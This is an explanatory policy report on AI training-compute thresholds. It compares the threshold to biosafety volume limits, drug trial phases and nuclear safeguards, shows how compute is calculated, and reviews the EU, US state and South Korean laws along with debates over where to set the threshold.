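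Volume alone can therefore change how the NIH guidelines treat an experiment. Most work with modified baker's yeast is exempt, but large-scale experiments are not. A laboratory can usually grow 9 litres of a harmless modified yeast without approval, but it has to ask its institution's biosafety committee before growing 11 litres.

Stricter rules apply to large-scale work with organisms that would need the second-highest level of containment in an ordinary laboratory. NIH's *Appendix K-I. Selection of Physical Containment Levels* requires the institution to give workers regular medical examinations, keep samples of their blood serum and investigate any unusual illness. These checks could reveal a danger that nobody had predicted.

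No known scientific law links the volume of a culture to its danger. A tonne of harmless yeast is still harmless, while a few cells of a dangerous organism could multiply after they escape. A larger volume mostly makes spills more likely and bigger. Volume is easy to measure, though, and the threshold has stayed at 10 litres for half a century, while NIH has exempted much of the routine work below it. The threshold has lasted partly because crossing it has modest consequences, so people can support having a committee review the plan without believing that the eleventh litre is dangerous.

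### New drugs

Chemists can't reliably predict from a molecule's structure how it will affect people, so drug regulators require companies to test a new compound on animals and then on gradually larger groups of people. In the United States, a company must send its animal results and trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration, which has 30 days to object before the first trial can start.

US regulations describe three phases of drug trials before approval. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and examines how the body handles the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients and provides more information about the drug's benefits and risks. The regulator can stop a trial at any point.

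The groups have to grow because small trials miss rare harms. If a drug seriously harms a fraction p of the people who take it, the probability that a trial of n people includes no such case is (1 − p)^n. This probability is 5% when p ≈ 3/n. So if none of 30 volunteers is seriously harmed, researchers can be 95% confident only that the drug seriously harms fewer than about 1 person in 10. After 3,000 patients without a case, the limit falls to about 1 in 1,000.

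Starting small also limits the damage when predictions fail. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers took an experimental antibody called TGN1412 at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Staff had dosed them minutes apart, too soon to see how the first volunteer would react. European guidance now recommends waiting between doses for the first few participants.

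A drug's effects usually grow with the dose, but the safe dose is different for each drug. Regulators don't need a single danger threshold for all compounds, because trials find the safe dose of each one. They can also control the dose and the number of people exposed, and both are easy to measure. The trial results remain valid after approval because the company can't change the drug's composition without telling the regulator.

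### How well AI training fits

Many people defend the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that AI training resembles uranium enrichment because each depends on an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate, which for AI is advanced chips. It adds that large data centres are as visible as power stations, citing a 960-megawatt Amazon campus supplied by a nuclear plant. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections among the strongest precedents for binding AI rules.

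*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that software is hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, and that people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

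The two sides are partly arguing about different things, so both could be right. Defenders mostly claim that governments can control the input, while many of the critics' objections are that the input is a poor indicator of the danger.

Training compute is a less reliable measure of danger than a quantity of highly enriched uranium. The uranium has the same properties whoever produced it, but two developers can use the same amount of compute and get models with very different abilities. A FLOP count is more like the volume of a bacterial culture, in that a large one is a reason to look at a project more closely but doesn't show that it is dangerous.

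Enrichment resembles training in one useful way. A plant that has enriched uranium to 20% has little work left to reach weapons grade, and a developer that has finished pre-training may likewise need little additional compute to improve a particular ability, as in the mathematics example from Erben and colleagues. A threshold therefore has to be well below the level that worries the regulator. Unlike nuclear regulators, AI regulators do not know even roughly where that level is.

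A developer can measure its training compute more easily than an outsider can, because it has the training plans and records. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. An inspector who arrives a year late can still weigh a stock of uranium, but calculations leave no material behind, so the inspector has to reconstruct a training run from logs and electricity records. Hatz also cites Baker, who is more optimistic and argues that inspecting AI hardware could become about as manageable as nuclear inspection if governments develop the methods in advance. Unlike the IAEA, a national regulator can fine a company in its own country that refuses to let inspectors in.

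Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, but the compute needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods, and nobody knows how far it can fall. Governments have had a similar problem with export limits for supercomputers and size limits for banks, which they had to revise as computers became faster and banks grew.

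An even larger difference is that models can be copied. Careful accounting can reveal the theft of 25 kg of uranium, but a stocktake would not reveal that a model had been copied, because the original would still be there. The thief would also need only enough compute to run the model, which is much less than was needed to train it. Hatz notes that the release of trained models has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Limits on training can slow the creation of a dangerous model, but they do little to contain one that has already spread.

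### Rules that could carry over

AI regulators could still borrow some of the rules, even though no other hazard closely matches AI. Tiers are probably the easiest to adopt. A single threshold for an uncertain proxy will either be low enough to burden many harmless projects or high enough to miss dangerous ones. With two thresholds, a regulator can ask many developers for a simple notification and keep expensive duties for a few. Errors at the lower threshold then do little harm, as with the 10-litre line.

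An addition rule would stop developers from avoiding a threshold by dividing up the training. If a developer trains a model with 60% of the threshold amount of compute and later trains it further with another 50%, each run is below the threshold, but the finished model has used 110%. A regulator also has to decide which quantities to add together. The chemical rule adds up substances on the same site that pose the same type of hazard, because they can contribute to the same accident. For AI, it makes more sense to add up the compute that went into each model, since two unrelated models don't become more capable because one company owns both.

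A regulator could also weight quantity by quality. The IAEA does this with a unit called the effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the mass in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 25 kg at 20% counts the same as 400 kg at 5%. An AI regulator might give more weight to compute spent on training a model in a dangerous field. It would have to base its weights on judgement and revise them often, because it would lack the physics that guides nuclear experts.

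Staged exposure may be the most useful precedent, because it doesn't require knowing how danger relates to quantity. A developer can give a new model to a small group and watch for problems before giving more people access. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and later added more.

The statistics of drug trials apply less well to AI models. The 3/n rule holds only if the trial's participants resemble later users. This may be roughly true for accidental harm, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, but not for deliberate misuse. A trial with 3,000 trusted users may include no one who wants to build a weapon, so it would reveal little about what such a person could do with the model. Releasing a model in stages also works only while the developer can still withdraw it, which is impossible once anyone can download the parameters.

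## Why do AI laws count training compute, and whom do they cover?

The European Union, South Korea and three American states all use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra legal duties, although it has weaknesses as a measure of danger. The main reason is that a regulator can learn how much compute a model will take before the model exists, when there is little else to measure.

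### The argument for compute

The argument for counting training compute is that it roughly tracks a model's capability and risk. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that more people rely on a more capable model, so its failures matter more. They call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", but prefer it because better measures are harder to use.

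One advantage of counting training compute is that a company knows roughly how much a large training run will take before it starts, because it has to reserve thousands of chips and plan the run carefully. The company can therefore protect the model against theft from the first day of training. Test scores are available only after training, and user numbers only after release.

Outsiders can also check compute without learning many secrets. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, even if it never sees the model's design or training data. Compute is also hard to manipulate. If the law depended on a test score, a developer could make its model do worse on that test and lose little real ability, but cutting compute would make the whole model worse unless the developer had also found a more efficient training method.

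A compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and for one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million. They assume a low rental price for chips and leave out salaries and earlier experiments, so the real cost is higher. Few universities or start-ups can afford this, although more will as computing gets cheaper.

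Because compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler want regulators to use it only as a first filter. A developer above the threshold would notify the authorities and test its model, and the safeguards required for the model would depend mostly on the test results. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose, but the number of users does not determine what they must do about those risks. Many AI rules need no compute threshold, because a system built with little compute can still cause harm, as when a biased hiring program treats applicants unfairly.

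Heim and Koessler are partly answering Hooker (2024), who doubts that compute tracks risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Using compute as a filter addresses part of this objection, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold does some paperwork and testing, and the regulator can then leave the model alone. But the law may never require anyone to test a dangerous model below the threshold.

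### Two ways to measure a training run

A developer can calculate training compute from its hardware or from the model. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve (their utilisation) and the length of the run. Chips can't sustain their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, on 20,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and utilisation is 40%:

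20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The other method is the rule of six times parameters times tokens. If the model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 26 trillion tokens, the result is almost the same:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (26 × 10^12) ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The run is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the most capable models, and below the 10^26 that the American states and South Korea use. At this speed, the chips would pass 10^25 after about two weeks and reach 10^26 after 145 days.

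Each method can be inaccurate. Utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%, so an outsider who knew only the number of chips and the dates could estimate this run's compute at anywhere from 3.1 × 10^25 to 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips' peak speed also depends on numerical precision, roughly doubling when they use 8 bits per number instead of 16.

The parameter method can overestimate compute when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion per token, the correct total would be 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. Counting all 400 billion would give ten times that figure.

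The two methods usually agree fairly well. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the simple parameter rule gave a total about 6% below a detailed calculation. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use their geometric mean, the square root of their product.

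The EU accepts either method. In July 2025 the European Commission published *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explain how it will apply the AI Act. The Commission asks for an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. That error is small compared with the tenfold gap between thresholds, but it matters close to one of them. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10^25.

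### What belongs in the total

Larger disagreements concern which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They point out that researchers derived the scaling laws from pre-training, and that post-training usually adds only about 1% to the total compute. Counting everything would also mean measuring a model again whenever someone fine-tuned it. But they acknowledge that post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would.

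The argument that post-training is too small to matter has weakened since DeepSeek-R1, whose post-training used a much larger share of its compute. A later study by Erben and colleagues, including Heim, counts all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, whatever the stage. The AI Act's introductory text also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model.

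Generating synthetic data can take far more computation than training on it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training would leave out more than 99% of the computation.

Erben and colleagues would count the computation used to generate training data when the data depends on the current state of the model in training, as AlphaGo Zero's games did. They would leave out synthetic text that other developers could reuse, partly because an auditor can't reliably tell it from human writing. The Commission instead requires developers to count the computation that produced the data, including any samples they threw away, unless the data is public.

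Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, creates a bigger gap. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of private training text for a 40-billion-parameter model. Generating the text takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and training the small model takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The total under the Commission's guidelines is 5.2 × 10^24, about half the EU threshold, because it excludes the 6.2 × 10^25 used to train the larger model. Yet the small model may have learned much of what the larger one could do.

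The rules for modified models are also lenient. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the amount that brings a new model under the strictest rules. Even then, the company mainly has to document its own changes. The Commission wants to avoid burdening the many businesses that adapt models for their own use, but a company could make a dangerous improvement with much less compute.

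### How to detect false reports

A developer could report too little compute to stay below a threshold, or not report a training run at all. Comparing the two methods can reveal some false reports. If the developer in the example claimed to have used only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, its 20,000 chips would have run at about 6% utilisation over the 90 days. That is so far below the usual range that a regulator would want an explanation.

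Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators also use electricity consumption to estimate how long the chips were working. These checks make lying harder because the developer has to keep several figures consistent. Lying is still possible because the developer supplies most of the figures, and honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

Cloud companies could provide independent evidence because they already keep usage records for billing. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where EU regulators may have no right to the records. A developer could also divide its work between cloud companies or use its own chips.

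Regulators could look for unreported training runs by keeping a register of large computing clusters and requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, much as banks identify theirs. A model that performs unusually well for its reported compute would also deserve a closer look, although its developer may have found a better training method. Employees can also provide information, and the AI laws of California and Illinois protect those who report violations.

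### The first American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. Companies that planned to train a model with more operations than that had to notify the federal government, explain how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

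In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut these models down, and prohibited them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. The state could have sued developers whose violations led to such harm.

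Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used for risky purposes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports a similar complaint from other critics, that size thresholds miss smaller models trained more efficiently.

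Newsom's objection is strongest for general models that become dangerous through better training methods, since targeted rules can cover specialised ones. But he still accepted a compute threshold in SB 53, a narrower bill he signed in September 2025. It kept the vetoed bill's 10^26 threshold but dropped most of the other requirements. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 53 followed the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom set up after the veto.

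### The European presumption

The AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this threshold after looking at eight models with roughly a billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-3, from 2020, would be above the threshold.

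The number is only a guide. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, while a smaller model could be if it handles a wide range of tasks well. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Those that release a model openly and free of charge are exempt from most of the documentation requirements.

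Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which Article 51 defines mainly by "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these capabilities before training, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer must test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the developer releases the model openly.

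A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute will pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before pre-training begins, so it will often hear about a model months before anyone can test it.

The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must provide evidence, such as test results or forecasts. Before training, it would have only forecasts, which predict particular abilities poorly. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason for an exemption, because a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses risks that the developer must manage. A developer that receives an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

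The presumption will become easier to rebut as AI advances. The Commission compares each model with the most advanced ones at the time, so a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could be among the best one year and ordinary two years later. Some experts who advised the Commission want a higher threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This partly answers Newsom's objection, but someone must first notice what the smaller model can do, and its developer has no duty to run the tests that would show it.

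### The American states and South Korea

*Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first American state law specifically on advanced AI. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which its legislature amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The laws mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. They don't require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

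South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP. To qualify, a system must also meet all of the decree's conditions about how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

| Law | Compute threshold | Extra conditions | Main duties | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
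|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | 10^25 | None, but the developer can rebut the presumption and the Commission can add smaller models | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, protect the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
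| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
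| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Advanced technology and serious potential effects | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |

Law firms describe the amended New York law slightly differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized", but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that New York also requires more than $100 million in compute costs. The version New York's legislature passed in 2025 included that condition. It would make little difference today, because a training run that meets the compute threshold usually costs about that much.

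The states combine compute with other tests. Under the Illinois law, for example, any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". It must publish basic information about each model it releases and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

From 2028, a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards, and an independent auditor checks each year whether it has met the law's requirements. It must also send the state regular summaries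 of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, because the law uses compute to determine which developers must examine their models, and the results guide the choice of safeguards.

The revenue condition protects small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. A start-up with almost no sales could spend a billion dollars of investors' money on training. It would still have to publish basic information and report incidents, but it would be exempt from the framework and audit requirements. The Illinois law's fines for failing to publish or report also apply only to large developers.

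The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, while Illinois could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation. The publicity from a failed audit might matter more to such a company than the Illinois fine.

### Who is covered

These laws can apply to companies based elsewhere. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the state laws cover developers based elsewhere if their models are available to users in the state. It reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

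The state laws may not last. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that threatens to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. Some states narrowed their laws in response, but California, New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs. In June 2026, two members of Congress from different parties proposed a national law that borrows from those three states' laws. The federal government's voluntary scheme, Executive Order 14409, sets no compute threshold.

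In the EU, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to notify the Commission before training it and then test it for systemic risks. California, New York and Illinois would not count it as a frontier model, even if tests showed that it could break into well-defended computer networks. The EU could also extend its rules to a smaller model with the same ability by designating it, but the Illinois law gives officials no such power. They can recommend changes in a yearly report, first due by January 2029, and the legislature would then have to amend the law.

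## How high should the threshold be, and what should it count?

A regulator that sets a threshold can mistakenly require tests and paperwork for a harmless model or leave a dangerous one unexamined. A higher threshold exempts more models of both kinds, so the best level depends on how much harm each mistake does.

### Weighing the two errors

A simple rule compares those costs. The regulator should cover a model if:

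(chance that the model is dangerous) × (share of the harm that scrutiny prevents) × (harm) > cost of scrutiny

Suppose that scrutinising a model costs $5 million, that a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm, and that scrutiny would prevent a fifth of that harm. Scrutinising a dangerous model then saves $2 billion on average, or 400 times the cost. The regulator should therefore cover any model with more than a 1 in 400 (0.25%) chance of being dangerous. Even if it applies this rule perfectly, most of the models it examines could be harmless.

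These figures are only guesses, and the answer moves a long way when they change.

| Guesses | Cost of scrutiny | Share of harm prevented | Harm | Chance of danger above which scrutiny pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 million | 20% | $10 billion | 0.25% |
| Greater harm | $5 million | 20% | $100 billion | 0.025% |
| Less harm | $5 million | 20% | $1 billion | 2.5% |
| Less effective scrutiny | $5 million | 2% | $10 billion | 2.5% |
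| More expensive scrutiny | $50 million | 20% | $10 billion | 2.5% |
| All three favour scrutiny | $1 million | 50% | $100 billion | 0.002% |
| All three count against it | $50 million | 2% | $1 billion | Never pays |

People can therefore agree about what a model is likely to do but disagree about whether the law should cover it. The share of harm prevented is probably the hardest figure to estimate, because it depends on whether tests find the danger and whether anyone acts on the results.

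To convert the rule's probability into a compute threshold, which is measured in FLOP, a regulator has to guess how quickly the chance of danger falls as training compute decreases. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a model trained with that much compute has a 2% chance of being dangerous. If the chance falls tenfold with each tenfold cut in compute, it reaches 0.25% at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If it falls only threefold with each tenfold cut, it reaches 0.25% at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between the two.

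The right threshold also depends on the duty it triggers. Notifying the authorities might cost a developer $10,000 and prevent 1% of the harm by giving them time to prepare. If a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in harm, notification would be worth requiring for any model with more than a 0.01% chance of being dangerous. This is a reason to set a low threshold for notification and a higher one for expensive tests.

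The calculation leaves out some drawbacks of scrutiny. If scrutiny delays a useful model, its users lose the benefits in the meantime. Regulators also have limited staff, so each harmless model they examine may leave less time for a dangerous one.

### Above, at or below the frontier

A regulator could set the threshold just above the compute of any existing model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom's veto in 2024, argues for this. Companies tended to release models of similar size and ability at around the same time, and nobody had found that the models then available could help an amateur build a biological weapon. A threshold above GPT-4 but below its expected successor would make developers test only the next group of models. If the tests found nothing dangerous, the regulator could raise the threshold again.

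Setting the threshold above all existing models imposes little burden, because only a few companies train models of unprecedented size. But it exempts existing models on the assumption that they are safe, which is harder to defend since several companies said in 2025 that they could not rule out their models helping novices make biological weapons. It would also miss dangerous abilities that developers add to existing models through cheap post-training.

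President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, more than had been used to train any model at the time. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to exceed it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

A threshold at the frontier covers only the most advanced models, while a lower one also covers models that are catching up. Erben and colleagues say the choice depends on the regulator's goal. A regulator that wants to learn what is coming can concentrate on the largest models, where new dangers will probably appear first. If it wants every model with a known dangerous ability to have safeguards, it needs a lower threshold, because other developers will later reach the same ability with less compute.

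When the EU agreed its AI Act in December 2023, the Act's threshold was close to the compute used to train the largest models, which included GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25. The threshold is now about one-fiftieth of the largest known training run, so it covers many models that are no longer among the most advanced.

### How many models each threshold covers

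In a list that runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It could not rule out that another 22 did too. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are estimated to have taken more than 10^26. The list includes models from a dozen developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco and the French start-up Mistral.

Most of these numbers are rough. Epoch AI describes its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the models. When developers published too little information, it often estimated compute from test scores. On models whose compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a model is above a threshold.

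Forecasts suggest that the numbers will grow quickly.

| Threshold | Known models, mid-2025 | Forecast for start of 2027 | Forecast for end of 2028 | Forecast for start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | – | 165 (103 to 306) | – |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | About 30 (10 to 80) | 81 (45 to 148) | 235 (61 to 528) |

The 2028 figures come from Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They projected the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and estimated how much of it would go into training models for release. They then divided that amount among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in recent years. The ranges are their 90% confidence intervals.

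The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and each range runs from a conservative scenario to an aggressive one. In the conservative scenario, investment stops growing because progress is disappointing, and only one or two developers keep training the largest models. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and by 2030 more than 50 models a year come close to the largest.

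Neither forecast gives the number of models a law would cover. Both start from a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, and Epoch AI counts a model and its post-trained versions as one model. On the other hand, some of the models will be available only in China, where European and American rules don't apply.

The forecasts can still show what a lower threshold would cost. According to Kumar and Manning's median figures, lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 would add about 84 models by the end of 2028. Examining them at $5 million each would cost $420 million. If scrutiny of a dangerous model saves $2 billion on average, the lower threshold would pay for itself if the chance that one of the 84 is dangerous is more than about one in five.

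### The advice to raise the EU's threshold

In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including some from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. These are the researchers' views, not the Commission's, and the EU has not changed its threshold.

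Their main concern is the regulator's workload. A thorough assessment takes experts and time, and an office that has to assess hundreds of models may assess none of them well. Nobody knew how many models there would be, and the researchers' own projections for the year to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues accept that 10^25 could be reasonable if the EU wants to cover more than the frontier. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because that would bring in many old models. If a smaller model proved dangerous, the Commission could still designate it individually. Regulators may also know what to look for once a larger model has shown the same ability.

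The study bases its target of 10 to 20 models on a judgement about what a regulator can handle, not on an estimate of how many models are dangerous. If the 21st model had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the rule above would favour examining it, and it would make sense for a regulator short of staff to hire more. The advice makes more sense if the older models are much safer, or if each additional assessment makes the others worse.

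The recommended threshold may also miss the target. Epoch AI's median forecast is about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, which is more than 20. Erben and colleagues expected that the threshold would need to change and proposed reviewing it twice a year.

### A fixed number or a moving one

A law could tie the threshold to the largest known training run instead of repeatedly revising a fixed number. If the law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

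The main advantage of a moving threshold is a steady workload. Kumar and Manning expect it to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, though the number in any one year could range from 6 to 35. They expect a fixed threshold to cover more new models each year than the year before. The moving threshold therefore fits Erben and colleagues' target better than the fixed one they recommend.

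But a single large training run could change which models the law covers. Before Grok-3, the largest run in Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have risen from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP when xAI released Grok-3. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model would all have dropped below the threshold, although they were no safer than before.

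Erben and colleagues worry that companies would try to influence a moving threshold. A developer could exaggerate its largest run to free its smaller models from the rules, or conceal the run to keep its competitors covered. They suggest tying the threshold to the overall trend among leading models, which no single company could shift so easily.

They also warn that developers would find it harder to plan. A training run typically takes two to six months, and a competitor could move the threshold in the meantime. This may be less serious than it sounds, because the record for the largest run can only go up, and the usual surprise would be that a developer no longer had a duty it had prepared for. The greater problem is that a moving threshold rises as the largest runs grow, while the compute needed for a given dangerous ability falls as developers learn to train more efficiently.

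A moving threshold therefore suits a regulator that wants early warning of new abilities. For a known danger, a fixed threshold is safer, because the rules still cover a model after a competitor trains a larger one. A regulator could also use both, with a fixed threshold for basic safeguards and a moving one to select models for close examination.

### Counting money instead of computation

A law could also choose companies by their size and apply its duties to everything they build. One reason is that it is becoming harder to say what counts as a single model. Erben and colleagues note that developers update their models frequently and combine parts of several, so a regulator has to keep deciding whether a modified model is a new one. A law that covers companies could avoid many of these decisions.

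It could also cover a small model that learned from the company's larger one but took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Some precautions make more sense for a whole company than for a single model. Computer security is an example, because a thief who gets into the company's computers may be able to steal several models at once.

It is hard to decide which companies to regulate. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but a revenue threshold can leave out a well-funded start-up with little revenue, as it does in the American state laws. Research spending is a better guide to what a company can build, and it is known before a model earns any money. But the company decides which of its expenses to call AI research, so a regulator would need accounting rules as well as technical ones. Large companies that only use other developers' models might also have to comply needlessly.

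California already combines compute with revenue in its threshold. But *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting the state's law into practice, lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make.

### Counting users

A model with ordinary abilities can cause widespread harm if enough people use it. For example, a chatbot that gives slightly biased advice might matter little with a thousand users but affect public life with a hundred million. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) therefore proposes that the EU also consider a model's "reach", defined as the number of people who interact with the model directly.

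Under the proposal, developers would report their user numbers once those numbers passed a certain level. The count would include people who use the model through its own website or app and people who reach it through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The proposal would add to the EU's compute and capability criteria.

Counting users works poorly for the most severe dangers. A single person could use a model to build a weapon, and a developer learns how many users a model has only after releasing it. A threshold of a million users would not have covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic shared only with selected partners. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot count the people who run it on their own computers.

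A model can also affect people who never use it. A company might use one to screen job applications from thousands of people. For harm to applicants like these, a regulator would learn more from the number of decisions the model influences than from the number of users.

### Combining the conditions

How a law combines its conditions matters as much as the numbers it sets. Each extra condition narrows the law if a developer has to meet all of them, and widens it if meeting any one is enough. Transformer notes that versions of California's vetoed bill would have covered models that met a compute and cost threshold, as well as others with similar capabilities.

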